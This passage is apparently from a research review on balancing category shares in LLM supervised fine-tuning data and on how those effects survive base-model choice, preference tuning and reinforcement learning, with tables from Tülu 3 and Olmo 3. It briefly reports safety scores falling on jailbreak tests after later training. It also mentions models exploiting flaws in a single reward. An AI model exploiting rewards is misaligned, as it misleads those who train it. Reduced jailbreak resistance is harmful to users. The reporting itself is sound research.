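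Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025), in *Merge to Mix*, tested a simpler version that only chooses which datasets to include and weights them equally. They trained one model on each of six datasets for improving Llama 3 8B's Japanese, then merged these models to estimate the results of all 63 possible combinations. To check the estimates, they also trained models on the combined datasets. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57 on average, which is too weak to predict any one score well but still useful for finding promising combinations. The datasets chosen this way gave an average score of 0.489, compared with 0.403 for using all six and 0.512 for the best combinations found by full training.

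However, Tao and colleagues chose a different combination for each of nine tasks. A general assistant needs one mixture for all its tasks, and this experiment provides little evidence about how to find it.

Newer methods use unequal weights. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, apply them to midtraining for models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and report that rankings of mixtures based on merged models have a correlation above 0.9 with rankings from real training. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) uses a similar method for pretraining, and mixes general data into each copy's training to preserve its general abilities. Merging doesn't show what happens when a model sees the same examples from a small SFT category eight times, because it only changes how much weight each copy gets.

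### When lower loss doesn't help

Most of these methods minimize a loss, but a lower loss may not mean more useful answers or higher benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found this when they reweighted Orca, a collection of older language tasks. For Llama 3.1 70B, the calculated shares gave the lowest average perplexity of the four divisions, 1.643, and the original shares gave the highest, 1.668. Yet the original shares did best on tests, averaging 57.2 compared with 54.8 for the calculated shares. Li and colleagues point out that the held-out data didn't resemble the tests, and they recommend defining categories by skill, as Tülu 3 does. But the IFEval score fell at 70B even though Tülu 3 has a category for instruction following, the skill IFEval tests.

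Adding up perplexities also gives more weight to categories with higher perplexity. With Tülu 3's original shares, the 70B model had a perplexity of 3.53 on general chat and 1.29 on math, so a 1% improvement in chat lowers the sum almost three times as much as a 1% improvement in math. This may partly explain why the calculation cut math's share so sharply.

Researchers can instead try to predict the test scores themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, does this for pretraining mixtures. It fits a formula for each of 13 benchmarks, using the model's losses on ten validation sets and on its own answers. The formulas ranked a mixture rich in SFT-style data last of three on 11 benchmarks, but that mixture had the highest average score in extended training runs of a 1.5B model. Either the predictions were wrong or the ranking depends on model size and training length.

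The best shares change with the budget and the model. In the grid experiments, different mixtures performed best at different budgets. Models from the same family had similar patterns, however, and Li and colleagues suggest that shared pretraining data is the reason. If that is right, the best proxy for a large Qwen model is a small Qwen model, and a developer who switches to Llama should repeat the calculation.

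The best SFT shares can't be calculated just from what a base model has already been trained on. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) tests a rule that gives more SFT data to categories with less midtraining data. If category $d$ made up $M_d$ percent of midtraining, its SFT share is proportional to $\max(0, 60 - M_d)$. For example, five categories that made up 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of midtraining would make up 5%, 20%, 22.5%, 25% and 27.5% of SFT. Compared with a balanced SFT mixture of the same size, this rule did not close the gaps that midtraining had left.

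## How much of the effect survives the base model and later training?

The effects of an SFT mixture can last through later training, but the base model and the later stages often have larger effects. Reinforcement learning tends to shrink differences between models in the skills it trains directly and leave other differences in place. The direct evidence is thin, because the experiments that vary SFT and test again after reinforcement learning change the amount, repetition or diversity of the data, not the categories' shares.

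### The same mixture on different base models

Lambert and colleagues trained four base models on the full Tülu 3 mixture.

| Base model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 91.1 |

Switching the base model from the 8B Llama to the slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B adds 18 points on MATH, compared with the 8 points that all of Tülu 3's math data adds on Llama. On the easier GSM8K, the switch adds 3 points and the math data adds 12. Perhaps SFT can teach a model of this size to solve grade-school problems reliably, while competition problems depend more on math learned in pretraining.

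Llama and Qwen differ in many ways, so the two Qwen models make a cleaner comparison. They are the same size, but Qwen 2.5 Math was pretrained on extra math. After the same SFT, it scores 7 points higher than the other model on both tests.

Midtraining can matter even more. The table shows average math and code scores for the Olmo 3 base models, before any SFT.

| After | 7B math | 7B code | 32B math | 32B code |
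|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 29.8 |
| Midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 39.7 |
| Long-context training | 54.4 | 30.6 | 61.4 | 39.7 |

Midtraining raised the 7B model's math score by 36 points, using less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining. The next stage, which teaches the model to handle long documents, lowered the math score by 5 points for the 7B model and 8 points for the 32B model, even though two thirds of its data came from the midtraining mixture.

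Some of the midtraining gain comes from data that resembles an SFT mixture. Ettinger and colleagues compared two 100-billion-token versions of an earlier midtraining mixture. Including instruction data and reasoning traces raised the math score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the code score from 23.3 to 24.4.

### From SFT to the final model

The next table shows the 8B Tülu 3 model's scores through its later training stages. During development, the team did not look at scores on the tests marked "unseen".

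| Test | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| IFEval-OOD (unseen) | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| BigCodeBench (unseen) | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

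Preference tuning adds 10.5 points on MATH, more than the SFT math data adds, but only 0.7 points on DeepMind Mathematics, a test of 56 kinds of math question. Removing the math data from SFT lowers the DeepMind Mathematics score by 9 points, from 32.3 to 23.3. The SFT math data therefore has a much larger effect on unfamiliar math than both later stages combined. However, the trained models tended to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format that MATH often requires and DeepMind Mathematics does not. Lambert and colleagues found that this interfered with the reasoning and the grading, so preference tuning may have improved the model's math more than the 0.7-point gain suggests.

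The safety average falls instead, mostly because of lower scores on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The drop on one such test, Do-Anything-Now, from 88.3% to 62.0%, accounts for more than half of the decline. The score on XSTest, which also rewards answering harmless requests, rises from 90.4% to 93.3%, so the model may simply have become less inclined to refuse. Its final safety average is still about 10 points above that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

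These changes depend on model size. At 70B, IFEval rose only from 82.1% to 83.2% over the two later stages. At 405B, preference tuning lowered MATH from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%.

### Balance in the later stages

The later stages have their own mixtures, which can differ greatly from the SFT mixture. Precise instruction following makes up 3.2% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts but 35% of the 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model, including the 65,530 prompts that the team held back from SFT. RLVR uses about 30,000 prompts, half for precise instruction following and half for math. The recipe as a whole therefore trains this skill much more than its SFT mixture suggests.

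For the 7B Olmo 3 Think model, the shares shift at every stage.

| Share of prompts (%) | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 37.8 | 9.7 | 28.8 |
| Code | 29.5 | 11.7 | 22.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 15.8 | 11.4 | 28.8 |
| Chat | 4.0 | 21.2 | 20.4 |
| Science | 4.4 | 10.6 | – |
| Safety | 4.0 | 5.9 | – |
| Other | 4.6 | 29.4 | – |

The "Other" category in the preference-tuning data is mostly UltraFeedback and FLAN. The chat prompts for reinforcement learning include some college exam questions, so that stage may contain a little science.

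Ettinger and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on individual datasets, then combined the most promising ones in roughly equal amounts. They included slightly more math and instruction-following data because training on those had seemed most effective.

Category balance also matters at this stage. When the team trained only on instruction-following prompts, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Training on the full mixture produced similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high, because a judge model also rewarded good chat answers. The mixed run received lower rewards in each category during training than runs on that category alone, but it scored about as well or better on the tests. The team suggests that mixing makes it harder for the model to exploit flaws in any one reward.

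Category shares in preference data are harder to interpret, because the model learns from the contrast between two answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. Starting from a development model with an average score of 70.3, further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the score to 64.5, while preference tuning on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The same prompt can therefore be useless or harmful in one stage and helpful in another. The Tülu 3 team also used personas to make preference sets for math, code and instruction following, and only the instruction-following set improved the score it targeted.

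### Does the order matter?

One round of SFT can help the next. Ettinger and colleagues started Olmo 3 Instruct from the Think SFT model, and they tested this choice by training an intermediate 7B version with and without Think SFT first.

| Test | Without Think SFT first | With Think SFT first |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| HumanEval | 63.8 | 68.7 |
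| LiveCodeBench | 13.0 | 17.1 |
| IFEval | 81.0 | 84.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.5 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Average of ten tests | 44.5 | 47.8 |

The answers were hardly any longer and contained no leftover reasoning traces. Some of what the model learned from the first mixture therefore survived a complete change in how it answers. But the second model had far more training in total, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the shares in either mixture.

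The Instruct mixture includes math, code and instruction following, which probably helped preserve those skills, as a little math did in the chat stage of the 2023 LLaMA experiments.

SFT after reinforcement learning seems riskier. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, measured how far each method moves a model's parameters $\theta$ over $T$ training steps:

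$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert_2$$

SFT moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did in every layer. Undoing a random half of the changes lowered the average score on six reasoning tests from 35.5 to 29.9 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but only from 29.3 to 28.4 for the SFT model. Reinforcement learning apparently makes small changes, nearly all of which matter, and a later round of SFT could easily overwrite them.

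It is still a hypothesis that large changes do the most harm when they fall on the parameters that reinforcement learning relied on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues alternate SFT with reinforcement learning. During SFT, they freeze the parameters that reinforcement learning changed most and train only on problems the model often fails. They report better reasoning scores than earlier methods with 1.5% of the SFT data. Because they changed the data and the freezing together, this result alone can't show how much the freezing helped.

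SFT can also produce some of the same gains as reinforcement learning (RL). In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), RL raised a base model's average math score from 42.7 to 50.9. SFT on answers from either the RL-trained model or Qwen3-14B did about as well or better. The best SFT mixture took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

### Why reinforcement learning might erase SFT differences

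In Olmo 3's version of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The training signal for answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting a useful group is

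$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, this is about 8% when $p$ is 1% and 83% when $p$ is 20%. An SFT mixture that raised the success rate on a kind of problem from 1% to 20% would let the model learn from those problems about 11 times as often. This is the best argument that SFT determines what later stages can build on.

The same formula also implies that differences can shrink, because only about a third of the groups are useful when $p$ is 95%. The Olmo 3 team also removed prompts that its 7B model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains mostly on whatever SFT taught least well, provided that the model sometimes succeeds at it.

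The team's experiments fit both parts of this account. The team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model twice, starting once from the SFT model and once from the preference-tuned one. The table shows how many points the preference-tuned model led by before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Lead before reinforcement learning | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
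| LiveCodeBench | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| IFEval | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| GPQA | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.4 | 3.6 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The gaps shrink in math, coding and instruction following, which the reinforcement learning trained directly. They grow on GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, and the preference-tuned model keeps its lead on AlpacaEval. These are single runs, and GPQA scores typically vary by about 1.5 points between runs. The experiment varies preference tuning, not the SFT mixture, so it is only indirect evidence about category shares.

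Longer reinforcement learning can raise a score far above its SFT level. The 32B Think model scored 37.0% on IFBench after SFT, 47.6% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 68.1% after 2,300. A difference of a few points between two SFT mixtures would matter little next to that 31-point gain. Over the same training, the model's GPQA score rose only from 55.7% to 56.7%. If a developer's SFT mixture has too little science data and its reinforcement learning has none, the later training probably won't make up for the shortage.

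### When SFT effects last

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that SFT can limit a model even after reinforcement learning. The paper gave versions of one model different amounts of general SFT, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the harder MATH problems. After ten SFT steps, or about 5,000 examples, final scores were close to those of the version with no SFT. More than 20 steps lowered them substantially. However, the reinforcement learning lasted at most 100 iterations, so the weaker versions might have caught up with more training.

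This result conflicts with common practice. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, finds that SFT followed by reinforcement learning typically gives the highest reported scores when a reliable reward model is available. The kind of SFT data may explain the difference. Olmo 3's Think models learn from long reasoning traces, whereas a general instruction dataset may teach a model to answer too briefly for hard math.

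The effects of training before SFT can also last. The Olmo 3 team applied reinforcement learning directly to two early base models with different midtraining data. The model midtrained on too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer answers, check its work or backtrack.

Scores measured right after SFT can rank datasets differently from scores measured after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that training repeatedly on fewer examples, or at a higher learning rate, gives better scores before reinforcement learning. In one comparison, more diverse data without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT but 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning. This matters for rebalancing because enlarging a small category often means repeating its examples.

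Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar reversal one stage later. When they prepared the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, they limited how much longer the preferred answer could be than the rejected one. The model then wrote shorter answers and scored lower on math, but it performed better after reinforcement learning. They suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in the 7B model's training.

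Comparisons of whole SFT mixtures rarely include tests after later training. The TuluTalk team tested again after preference tuning, but TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk was small enough to be chance both then and right after SFT. A team choosing between two SFT mixtures would learn more by comparing the models after a short run of its later training stages than by comparing them right after SFT.
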